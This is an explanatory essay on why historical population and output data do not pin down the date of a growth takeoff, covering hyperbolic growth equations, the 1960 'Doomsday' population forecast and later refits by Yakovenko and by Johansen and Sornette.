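# Dating a technological takeoff from historical growth data, and why the data do not fix the date

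## Takeoffs, growth rates and what it means for a date to be identified

A takeoff is a large, lasting rise in the growth rate of an economy or a technology, relative to its earlier history. The Industrial Revolution is the usual example, and the spread of farming some ten thousand years earlier is another. For more than sixty years, a small number of researchers have tried to date the next one by fitting a curve to estimates of world population or output going back thousands of years and finding the point at which the curve shoots upward. In one such fit, from 1960, world population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. Economic historians use much the same figures to date the Industrial Revolution itself.

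Even if growth has sped up over history, we may still have no good way to date the next acceleration. Explaining why requires some definitions and one equation.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate, g, is the percentage by which a quantity grows in a year. Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, so the doubling time stays the same however large the quantity gets. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so it doubles every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that at 30% a year it would double every two or three years.

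An exponentially growing economy adds more each year in absolute terms, but its growth rate stays constant. The everyday sense of "exponential", roughly "faster and faster", is therefore misleading here. When the growth rate itself rises, growth is superexponential and doubling times shrink. The table compares two invented economies that both start at size 100 with a growth rate of 1% a year. The superexponential economy's growth rate then rises with the square root of its size.

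| Size | Exponential: year reached | Growth rate | Superexponential: year reached | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 200 | 69 | 1% | 59 | 1.4% |
| 400 | 139 | 1% | 100 | 2% |
| 800 | 208 | 1% | 129 | 2.8% |
| 1,600 | 277 | 1% | 150 | 4% |
| 3,200 | 347 | 1% | 165 | 5.7% |

The two economies stay close for about two generations. In year 59 the exponential one stands at 180 and the superexponential one at 200. After that they diverge. The first five superexponential doublings take 59, 41, 29, 21 and 15 years, each about 71% as long as the one before. Intervals that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, in this case 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 200.

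### The basic equation

Write y for the size of the economy (or the population) and t for time in years. The equation behind most of the dates is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where dy/dt is the amount added per year, s is a positive constant that sets the pace, and B is the growth exponent. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues introduced it for population in 1960; the notation comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Divide both sides by y and the left side becomes the growth rate:

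g = s·y^B

B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is zero, g equals s at every size and growth is exponential. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets bigger. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic, which is a kind of superexponential growth. The superexponential economy in the table has B = 0.5.

The solution, for an economy that starts at size y₀, is

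y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

With B above zero, the bracket shrinks steadily and hits zero at a definite time. A number raised to a negative power grows without limit as the number approaches zero, so y becomes infinite at

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

This is the singularity date. There is a handier way to write it. Since s·y₀^B is just the growth rate at the start, the time left until the singularity is 1/(B·g), with g as a fraction. The economy in the table has B = 0.5 and g = 0.01, hence 200 years. (Strictly, g in the equation is the rate at an instant. At a few percent it hardly differs from the yearly increase.)

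The singularity date is when the curve goes to infinity, though nobody expects actual output to do so. The economist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes in a plain-language companion essay, made fun of models in which a quantity would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

The usual explanation for B being above zero is that many people can use the same idea at once. Every farmer on Earth can use the design of a plough at the same time, although only one can use a given plough. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) borrows Thomas Jefferson's comparison to a man who lights his taper from another's without leaving the other in the dark. More people means more potential inventors, whose ideas raise output, and for most of history more output meant more people.

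Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled this loop mathematically with two assumptions. First, each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Second, following Malthus, population expands until income per person is back at subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which means B = 1. Kremer also shows that if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B drops to about two thirds. Growth still accelerates, but the singularity is 50% further away for the same growth rate today. The date therefore depends on whether inventions add fixed amounts or fixed percentages, which is very hard to observe.

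The loop can also break. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that it broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly steady 2% a year. Davidson asks whether AI systems could replace the missing people and close the loop again. The current version of that argument, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), requires the feedback to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. So a B above zero for the last ten thousand years does not guarantee that it will be above zero for the next fifty.

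### Four dates with one name

People who argue about the date of a takeoff often mean different dates. Suppose the superexponential economy from the table had grown at a steady 1% for the century before year 0.

By construction, growth starts to speed up in year 0. Nobody alive at the time could have noticed, because even after twenty years the growth rate has risen only from 1% to 1.1%.

A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a time series change, and statisticians have to estimate it. Suppose a statistician does this in year 150 by dividing the whole record into two periods of constant growth and choosing the dividing date that minimizes the squared errors. The estimate is near year 98. Another statistician who repeats the exercise in year 180 gets a date near year 145. Both use the same data up to year 150, but the second has thirty more years of fast growth, which make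 the estimated date later.

A takeoff can also be dated by when growth crosses a threshold. Davidson calls growth "explosive" above 30% a year, a level this economy passes in year 193. With a threshold of 3%, the date would be year 133. By Davidson's reading of Roodman's data, growth in real-world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

The singularity date is year 200, only seven years after growth reaches 30%. That gap depends on B, and would be 33 years at B = 0.1. It also depends on the economy staying on the curve. If growth had levelled off at 4% in year 150, a curve fitted to the years from 0 to 150 would still have its singularity in year 200, but growth would never reach 30%.

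One series, then, and defensible answers of 0, 98, 145, 193 and 200.

The onset is the shakiest of these, because it may not exist. The economist Oded Galor puts the takeoff from stagnation to growth at about 1750 for the developed regions and about 1900 for the less developed ones. *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (2016) disputes both dates using the same data that Galor relied on, and *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) gives the reason: a hyperbola stays nearly flat for a very long time and then climbs steeply, which looks like a sudden takeoff although the same equation holds throughout. If history really followed one smooth hyperbola, asking for the onset would be like asking where a hill begins. Threshold dates and a singularity date would still exist. (The 2015 paper does not expect anyone to reach the singularity,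 since it finds that growth has already left the hyperbola for a slower path.)

### The long-run series

Almost everyone who fits these curves uses the same few sources. For population, Kremer joined Edward Deevey's estimates for the deep past, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's estimates from 10,000 BCE onward, and United Nations figures for the twentieth century. The resulting series rises from 125,000 people in one million BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990.

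The main source for gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, is Angus Maddison, who made estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and then at shorter intervals. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, went much further back by multiplying Kremer's population figures by an estimated income per person. De Long extrapolated that income from the relationship between income and population growth that held from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. The three variants of the estimates put world output in the year 1 at $18.5 billion, $19.5 billion or $69 billion in 1990 prices. The highest leaves out De Long's admittedly rough fourfold allowance for kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800.

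Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with an output of $1.6 billion, which is four million people multiplied by $400 each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Before about 1800, an output series is largely a population series multiplied by an assumed income, and both have large errors.

### Identification

In econometrics, a quantity is "identified" if the data, together with stated assumptions, narrow it to one value. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, Lewbel (2018) requires that different values of the quantity imply different distributions of the observable data. If two values imply the same distribution, collecting more data cannot distinguish them.

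This problem differs from ordinary statistical imprecision, which shrinks as observations accumulate. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who drew it formally in 1949. For decades afterward, researchers treated a quantity as either identified or not. Manski's own field, partial identification, studies the cases in between, where data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value. For a takeoff date, a range narrow enough to be useful is sufficient, so "between 2040 and 2060" would count as identified and "some time after next year" would not.

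Growth history fits this scheme a little awkwardly because there is only one history to observe. Historians may still improve the figures for Rome or medieval China, but they cannot rerun the last ten thousand years to see how much of the timing was luck.

Growth data can settle the sign of B and still leave the date open. Suppose that GWP is growing at g = 3% a year and the data show that B lies between 0.3 and 1. Every value in that range means acceleration, but the time left to the singularity, 1/(B·g), could be anywhere from 33 to 111 years.

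That calculation assumes the equation is correct. Under other assumptions, the data can reveal even less about the date. For example, an economy might grow at 1% until some year T and at 10% afterward, with T unrelated to anything that happened before it. A record that ends in 2026, with growth still at 1%, rules out dates that have already passed, but it would be identical whether T were 2050 or 2150. Here the date is not identified at all, even with perfect data going back to the Neolithic.

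The singularity date of a hyperbola is easier to identify from past data because, within that family of curves and for given values of s and B, a singularity in 2050 implies a different past from one in 2150. Lewbel calls this identification by functional form, meaning that it holds if the functions in the model have a particular shape and may fail otherwise. For example, Roodman explains that in a model the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, population and technology can drive each other up faster and faster without ever reaching a singularity. Someone who preferred Lee's curve to the hyperbola could agree that growth accelerates but would have no t_c to report.

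Manski's law is that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, and he would apply it to an assumed functional form. Lewbel is less concerned, and recommends using functional form together with other sources of identification, with more confidence where they agree. Besides fitting the data well, the hyperbola has a basis in theory, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Roodman shows that it is a special case of the standard textbook growth models, once they let output feed back into technology as it already does into factories and machines. Roodman nonetheless treats the extrapolation as showing only a direction. In his view, output will not become infinite in 2047 or any other year, but it could become enormous, or the whole system could collapse.

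## The 1960 forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published a short paper called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. In it, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and gave the date on which the curve goes to infinity. That date has now passed, so we can compare the curve with sixty-six years of later population figures.

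### From births and deaths to a date

The paper begins with births minus deaths. If the average person's chances of having a child and of dying don't depend on population size, the growth rate is constant and the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually add crowding, which lowers the growth rate as numbers rise, so the population levels off along an S-shaped curve. This model fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

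Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were an exception because they can communicate. Among animals that can't, each additional neighbour mostly adds competition. People can form coalitions, and the paper uses game theory to compare a population with close enough links to a single player in a two-person game against nature. A larger coalition may play the game better, so that hazards kill fewer people and living conditions improve. Von Foerster's group therefore assumed, "tentatively", that the growth rate rises as a power of population. This is the equation g = s·y^B again, with B estimated from the data. They offered little evidence for the mechanism beyond the growth of cities and of mass communication. Kremer's model, which includes inventors and subsistence incomes, later gave a fuller reason for the same equation.

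For data they searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped any that they suspected of merely repeating another. Then they used least squares to find the three constants of the curve:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is world population and t is the calendar year. The stated error is 0.14 on the 1.79, 0.009 on the exponent and 5.5 years on the date. The population estimates typically lie about 7% from the curve, a close fit for figures that reach back to the Roman Empire.

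The exponent of 0.99 means that B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, almost exactly the value Kremer derived from theory in 1993. With B this close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next three doublings should have taken about 34, 17 and 8 years.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot defended extending such a curve beyond the last data point. They argued that, with the evidence available in their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own forecast extended the record by only 4%, and they estimated that it was accurate to within about ten years.

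The 4% is misleading because it compares lengths of time, about 67 years to come against the two thousand since Christ, while the curve has to predict growth. Population had doubled four or five times in those two thousand years, and the forecast required infinitely many more doublings in the remaining 4% of the time.

They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's series, and a single person, "Adam", 200 billion years ago, about eight times the universe's estimated age at the time. They conceded that their assumption about communication is less meaningful that far back.

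### How much of the date was a joke

Taken literally, 2026.87 is the early afternoon of Saturday 14 November 2026, and the error of 5.5 years either way runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. According to *The New York Times* in 1960, von Foerster arrived at 13 November when he "searched the center of this doom-time span for an appropriate date" and noticed a convenient Friday the thirteenth. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces the passage from a recent *Science* report. The date was also his birthday; he was born on 13 November 1911, according to NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026).

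Von Foerster and his coauthors derived the year from the data and chose the day as a joke. It is harder to tell how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern 2026) draws on his papers in the University of Illinois archives. He had trained as a magician in Austria, defended the paper with a straight face, and never wrote about human demography again. An early plan had humanity "choke" to death on the day, but he and his coauthors changed this to the funnier "squeezed to death". Von Foerster himself once mistook a joke for an attack. When *Science* sent him a joke letter that it planned to print, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it when he learned of his mistake at the last moment.

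There are also signs that he was serious. A woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him in November 1960 about women who had no choice but to bear unwanted children, and he answered that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. MacEachern does not think the exchange settles what he intended.

The paper reads most naturally as a serious warning about population growth with a joke for a title. Its subtitle predicts infinite population only if growth continues as it had for two millennia. Its last section proposes stopping that growth with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

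### Objections and replies

Many readers took the forecast literally, and some were furious. In March 1961, *Science* published *Doomsday*, a set of letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues, with a reply from the authors. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions.

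One objection was that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months that a pregnancy takes. This is true, and it rules out an infinite population, but it rules out little of the rest of the curve. By the formula, the doubling time falls below nine months only in the spring of 2025, a year and a half before the forecast date. Other limits on childbearing would apply sooner, but this kind of argument shows that the curve must eventually fail without giving much indication of when.

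In 1962 Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". His prediction was less accurate than the forecast, whose curve stayed close to world population for another thirty years.

The authors answered their critics again that April, in a piece that Stuart Umpleby's bibliography of the debate lists as *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for what would follow if certain trends continued, and "forecast" for a statement that something will happen. If the doomsday date was a projection, it isn't refuted by the fact that the trend ended, but the years in which the trend held don't count in its favor either. However, the 1960 paper also made a forecast, stating that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

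### The curve against the record

The table compares the formula's value for 1 January of each year with the actual population. The actual figures for 1960, 1987 and 2026 come from *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026), an essay written for 13 November 2026. The 1990 figure comes from Kremer, and the 2025 figure from NDTV. The 2023 figure is the World Bank's, as used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

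| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

(The last rows depend heavily on the month. NDTV quotes 131 billion for 2025, which is what the formula gives at midyear.)

For three decades, world population stayed slightly ahead of the forecast. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. SciTechDaily dates the first shortfall to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead in 1994. The forecast then quickly outgrew the actual population, passing today's 8.3 billion in 2004 and reaching 26.6 billion in 2020.

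The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that, in the early years, the hyperbola "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

That success is less impressive when growth rates are compared. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then declined. On the hyperbola, growth was only 1.5% in 1963, rising to 2.3% around 1984 and 2.5% by 1987. Between 1960 and 1987, world population grew from 3 billion to 5 billion and the formula's figure grew from 2.8 billion to 4.7 billion, both an average of 1.9% a year. The totals agreed because the real growth rate started above the curve's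 and ended below it. The growth rate had been out of line with the theory for a generation before population fell below the curve.

A critic in the 1970s could have noticed this by plotting growth rates instead of totals, but nobody could have in 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

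Fertility fell after 1960. Pielke attributes this to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities, with families choosing to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly under half of its 1960 level, which is close to what the paper had recommended, though this happened without the peoplo-stat it proposed. The model did not allow for such a choice. It assumed that more people always meant faster growth, and the data were used only to estimate how much faster.

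The stated error of 5.5 years therefore measured only how far the date could move, given the scatter of the 24 points, if the hyperbola held to the end. It did not include the chance that people would start behaving differently, and a closer fit to the first two millennia would have reduced the stated error without reducing that chance. The population growth rate peaked three years after publication and then began to fall.

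Commentators made much the same point when the day came. Slashdot quotes Birchenall calling the episode a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that he urges the same caution about present trends in artificial intelligence. He also made a mock forecast that if the whole world's population shrank at Japan's present rate, the planet would be empty by Tuesday 5 May 3108. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026), the demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. By that standard, a sixty-six-year forecast was unlikely to be right, whatever curve it used.

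Population growth slowed after 1963, but the estimates that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected still show doubling times shrinking over two thousand years. Disputing that earlier acceleration would require disputing the estimates themselves.

### A refit that gives 2030

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and got a singularity year of 2030. The date had moved by about three years, even though the data now included six more decades, most of them with slowing growth. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it comes partly from the way the new curve is built.

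Yakovenko divides the record into stages. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with population doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently along a curve whose growth rate is a constant plus a term proportional to population. That curve fits the data up to about 1700 and has its singularity in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year, for a given population, jumped roughly fourfold, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The record follows the steep hyperbola that leads to 2030 only after this jump, and it has visibly departed from that hyperbola since 2000.

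To see how a curve can have a singularity in 2030 when population is already levelling off, it helps to plot one divided by population instead of population. A hyperbola with B = 1 then becomes a falling straight line:

1/N = (t_c − t) / C

where C is a constant. The line reaches zero at the singularity date t_c, when N is infinite. The real points follow such a line fairly well until late in the twentieth century and then bend away above it, so they never reach zero. Yakovenko builds the bend into the formula:

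1/N = √((t_c − t)² + τ²) / C

The new constant τ is 32 years. Centuries before t_c it has little effect, and the curve nearly matches the old hyperbola. Close to t_c it dominates and keeps the right-hand side above zero, so population peaks at C/τ, or 8.23 billion, in the year t_c and then declines.

The refit can therefore still give a date of 2030 without predicting an infinite population. Data from the centuries before the slowdown, much of which the 1960 paper had already used, determine the straight part of the line. The slowdown mostly affects the fitted value of τ. The fitted t_c is then the year in which population would have become infinite if growth had never slowed.

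Oddly, the recent slowdown in population growth moves t_c earlier. The formula puts the peak at t_c, so a population that is levelling off must be close to t_c. Yakovenko explains that the straight line has to pass a little below the points for the bent curve to fit them, which pushes the date earlier. With his constants, the hyperbola without the bend gives about 3.5 billion people in 1960, half a billion too many, and 8.5 billion in 2000, more than are alive now. C itself is over 40% larger than the corresponding constant from 1960, so the two curves differ even though their dates are nearly the same.

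Other choices gave other dates. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used data up to 2000 and a hyperbola with no bend, and tried singularity years of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko grants that 2040 and 2050 also fit those data decently, but rules them out because no value of τ makes them fit the years after 2000. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza bent the hyperbola differently, so that the yearly increase peaks at the critical date while population keeps rising towards a ceiling. He put that date at 2007 and later moved it to 2000. Yakovenko rejects this version as incompatible with the date of 2030 that he gets from his own straight line.

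Yakovenko's predicted peak of 8.23 billion already looks somewhat doubtful. The United Nations estimate for 2026, which Pielke gives as 8.3 billion, is higher, and the UN expects about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko fitted his formula to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, and warns that the fit may not apply to the UN's. But the formula also implies a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, which would require a drop in births or a rise in deaths far beyond anything in the UN's projection.

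His results for the early stages weaken the 1960 paper more than his date supports it. If the data up to 1700 give a date of 3130, then a forecast made a century earlier, under Elizabeth I, would probably have missed the doomsday date by about a thousand years instead of the paper's 110. Birchenall finds that a forecast from further back would have erred in the opposite direction, because an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko extends the exponential growth of 10,000 to 3000 BCE and gets only 0.2 billion people today.

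## Why a small change in the fit moves the date by decades

The time left until the singularity is 1/(B·g) years, where B is the growth exponent and g is the current growth rate. Because B·g is small, a small change in either B or g can move the date by decades.

Start from g = s·y^B. When y rises by 1%, g rises by about B times 1%. Since y is rising at the rate g, the growth rate itself must be rising at the rate B·g, which means that

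dg/dt = B·g²

It is easier to follow 1/g, the number of years the economy would need to add its own present size at its present pace. By the chain rule, 1/g changes at the rate −(dg/dt)/g², so

d(1/g)/dt = −B

In other words, 1/g falls by B every year, in a straight line, however large the economy gets. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, which takes

T = (1/g) / B = 1/(B·g)

years. At 3% growth, for example, 1/g is 33.3. If B is 0.55, it loses 0.55 a year and runs out after 61 years.

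| Growth exponent B | Years left at g = 3% | Years left at g = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 56 | 24 |
| 0.55 | 61 | 26 |
| 0.50 | 67 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 333 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 3,333 | 1,429 |

Every row describes an accelerating economy, yet the date recedes without limit as B approaches zero. (This is a simplified calculation, with no random shocks and with B and g treated as known. If B is uncertain and might be close to zero, the waiting time has a long upper tail.)

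### Which input matters more

The value of 0.55 comes from Roodman's preferred fit to GWP since 10,000 BCE, and its standard error is 0.05. The constants from that fit also imply that an economy the size of the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7% a year. In Roodman's series, the world economy grew by 2.9% that year.

B and g enter the formula in the same way, so a 10% error in either one shifts T by about 10%. One standard error is 9% of B, which shifts T by five or six years when g is 3%. Using 3% instead of 7% for g adds 35 years to T.

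The choice between 3% and 7% depends on whether one thinks the recent slowdown is temporary. If it is, the ten-thousand-year curve still holds and the projection can start from 7%. If growth has changed for good, the projection would start from 3%, but there is then less reason to believe that B is still 0.55. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, growth in Roodman's series fell from 4.9% to 3.5% a year while output rose about sixfold. An estimate of B from those decades alone would be negative, so it would give no singularity date. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* similarly reports that a growth model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if researchers estimate one of its key parameters from more recent data.

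The standard error of 0.05 also understates how much B can vary. When Roodman used yearly figures after 1950, B was 0.43 and the median date was 2073. When he kept only every tenth year after 1950, plus 2019, B rose to 0.55 and the date moved 26 years earlier, to 2047. Roodman prefers the sparser data because yearly figures mix short-run dips and recoveries into an estimate of long-run growth, but the two values of B still differ by more than twice the standard error of either.

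B and g can also move in opposite directions. With the data cut off in 2000, Roodman's model gives B = 0.595 and a date of 2031. Using De Long's output estimates instead lowers B to 0.517, which on its own should make the date later. But the new fit also raises the implied growth rate at the end of the record, from about 5% to about 9% by the simple formula, so the date moves earlier, to 2022.

The forecast date also moves if growth stays at 3% and the estimate of B stays at 0.55. The formula puts the singularity 61 years away today and would still put it 61 years away in ten years' time, so the date becomes one year later every year.

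### Trading the exponent against the date

So far g has been an input, but the usual practice is to fit the whole curve at once and let the computer find both the exponent and the date. They are hard to separate. On a hyperbola, y is proportional to (t_c − t)^(−1/B), and the growth rate in year t is

g = (1/B) / (t_c − t)

Doubling both 1/B and the time left gives the same growth rate. A later date can therefore make up for a smaller B.

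Two curves fitted to roughly two thousand years of population figures have singularities half a century apart, although both imply that population was growing by about 1.5% or 1.6% a year in 1960. The 1960 curve had an exponent of 0.99 and a date late in 2026. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a similar curve to United Nations figures up to 1998 and got an exponent of 1.9 and a date of 2078.

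Older data can help distinguish such curves. Suppose two economies are the same size and both grow at 3% today, but one has B = 0.5 and the other B = 0.6. The first would reach its singularity in 67 years and the second in 56. If we trace both curves backwards, their sizes differ by only 5% fifty years ago, 12% a century ago, and more than half five hundred years ago. Estimates of B therefore depend largely on old figures, which are the least reliable and are useful only if the same equation held then.

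Johansen and Sornette, geophysicists at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran into this problem when they fitted population, De Long's estimates of world output, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, and other share indices that began in 1871 or later. They called the direct fit "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of exponent and date fitted almost equally well. The typical errors differed by at most a few percent, too little to choose between the combinations with such sparse and irregular data.

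Johansen and Sornette's remedy was to fix the date, t_c, before fitting the rest of the curve. With t_c set to 2040, for example, the logarithm of the data is plotted against the logarithm of t_c − t. If the data follow a power law with that date, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent. A straight-line fit has a unique answer, and Johansen and Sornette described their results as reliable.

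But each result depends on the chosen date. For the S&P index of American shares, their slopes, ignoring the minus sign, were 1.10 for 2040, 1.25 for 2050 and 1.40 for 2060. (They applied the curve to the logarithm of the series for shares and world output, so these slopes aren't comparable with those for population.) All three pairs of date and slope give the same growth rate in about 1967. This is the same trade-off as before, but each date has its own graph, so a reader who looks at only one won't see it.

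Johansen and Sornette looked at all three as a sensitivity test, which is a reasonable use. For population, moving the date from 2030 to 2050 improved the fit to recent centuries but somewhat worsened it for early ones. They concluded that the date had a "large uncertainty". Their evidence for acceleration didn't depend on the choice of date, because they had already shown that the logarithm of each series curves upward when plotted against ordinary time.

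Taking logarithms twice also changes the date. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2024), in *Global population*, used nearly the same form for population since about 1700, with the logarithm of population going to infinity, and got 2216. Yakovenko fitted an ordinary hyperbola to the same centuries and got 2030.

### Where 2052 came from

Johansen and Sornette added waves to the population curve to narrow the range of dates. Each interval between peaks is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the peaks converge on the singularity at t_c. If the waves are real, their timing provides information about the date in addition to the curve's overall steepness.

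Adding waves to the curve cut the typical error from 0.111 to 0.030 and gave a date of 2056, but a second solution gave 2079. The new curve has seven adjustable constants, and there were only 19 data points. Johansen and Sornette also noted that historical population figures have already been statistically smoothed in some way, which makes it risky to read much into small waves.

They then tested the result by adding or removing data points. Dropping up to three of the oldest points kept the date between 2053 and 2059. Changing the recent points moved it much more. Data up to 1998 gave 2056, but leaving out the 1998 figure gave 2043. Adding a single estimate for October 1999, when population reached six billion, gave 2062. Ending the data in 1970 gave 2034.

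Their headline date of 2052, give or take ten years, covers seven of these eight fits. It leaves out the one that ends in 1970, which they considered discrepant, and the alternative solution of 2079. The ten years is therefore the spread among fits to overlapping versions of one data set, not a confidence interval.

The Dow Jones index had about 2,500 monthly values, so a shortage of data was no longer the main difficulty. Johansen and Sornette used a still more flexible curve, discarded most of the fits because their constants looked implausible, and kept five. The best fit gave a date of 2053 with a typical error of 0.23582, and the next gave 2046 with an error of 0.23584. The third was 0.3% worse than the best and gave 2067. The other two gave 2009 and 2007 and fitted about 16% worse.

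Johansen and Sornette thought it remarkable that share prices and population gave nearly the same year. The agreement is some evidence for the date, since the two are very different measurements. But Johansen and Sornette had chosen among the share-price fits partly by how well the constants matched those from earlier stock market crashes, and 2046 fitted the prices practically as well as 2053. De Long's estimates of world output add little independent support, because he built them from population figures.

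Sornette later worked on a better way to handle the same difficulty in financial bubbles, where t_c is the most likely time for a bubble to end. In *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) acknowledged that earlier estimates of t_c had been "quite unstable". Their method starts from a profile likelihood, which finds the best values of all the other constants for each candidate date and calculates how probable the data would be with those values. Dates that do nearly as well as the best one go into an interval. Because a simple profile can give biased estimates, the method also corrects for uncertainty in the other constants.

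Filimonov and colleagues' method scores each possible date, so 2040 and 2060 can be compared, which the fixed-date graphs did not allow. If the scores have several peaks, they treat them as rival scenarios and compare their likelihoods. They tested the method on artificial prices and three historical bubbles, typically using windows of 100 to 750 days. For world history there are only a few dozen uneven estimates, so the same method would probably return a wide interval. It would also assume that growth follows the chosen curve, as Filimonov and colleagues say they assume for bubbles.

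### Could a Roman have calculated the date?

A stronger claim about these curves is that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome, given modern methods, would already have dated the takeoff to the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. The evidence is a graph of the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, both on logarithmic scales. Up to about 1960, the points lie close to a straight line.

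However, the graph assumes the date, as Johansen and Sornette's did. It measures time backwards from 2020, a year that someone in ancient Egypt would not have known to choose.

A fairer test is to stop Roodman's output series at various dates and apply 1/(B·g) to the latest growth rate at each one. The table does this with B = 0.55, which Roodman estimated from the whole record up to 2019. This gives the early forecasts an advantage, because an economist at the time would not have had the later data.

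| Year of forecast | Period used for growth | Growth per year | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 BCE | 3000–2000 BCE | 0.07% | about 660 |
| 1000 BCE | 2000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | about 1840 |
| 500 BCE | 1000–500 BCE | 0.14% | about 760 |
| 1 CE | 200 BCE–1 CE | 0.06% | about 3090 |
| 400 | 200–400 | 0% | never |
| 1000 | 900–1000 | 0.10% | about 2890 |
| 1500 | 1400–1500 | 0.37% | about 2000 |
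| 1700 | 1600–1700 | 0.13% | about 3140 |
| 1820 | 1700–1820 | 0.52% | about 2170 |
| 1870 | 1820–1870 | 0.84% | about 2090 |
| 1913 | 1870–1913 | 2.1% | about 2000 |
| 1960 | 1950–1960 | 4.6% | about 2000 |

The claim fails for Egypt and Rome. It does reasonably well from the nineteenth century onward, and the hit in 1500 looks like luck, since the forecasts for 1400 and 1700 are "never" and 3140. (Output shrank slightly in the century before 1400.)

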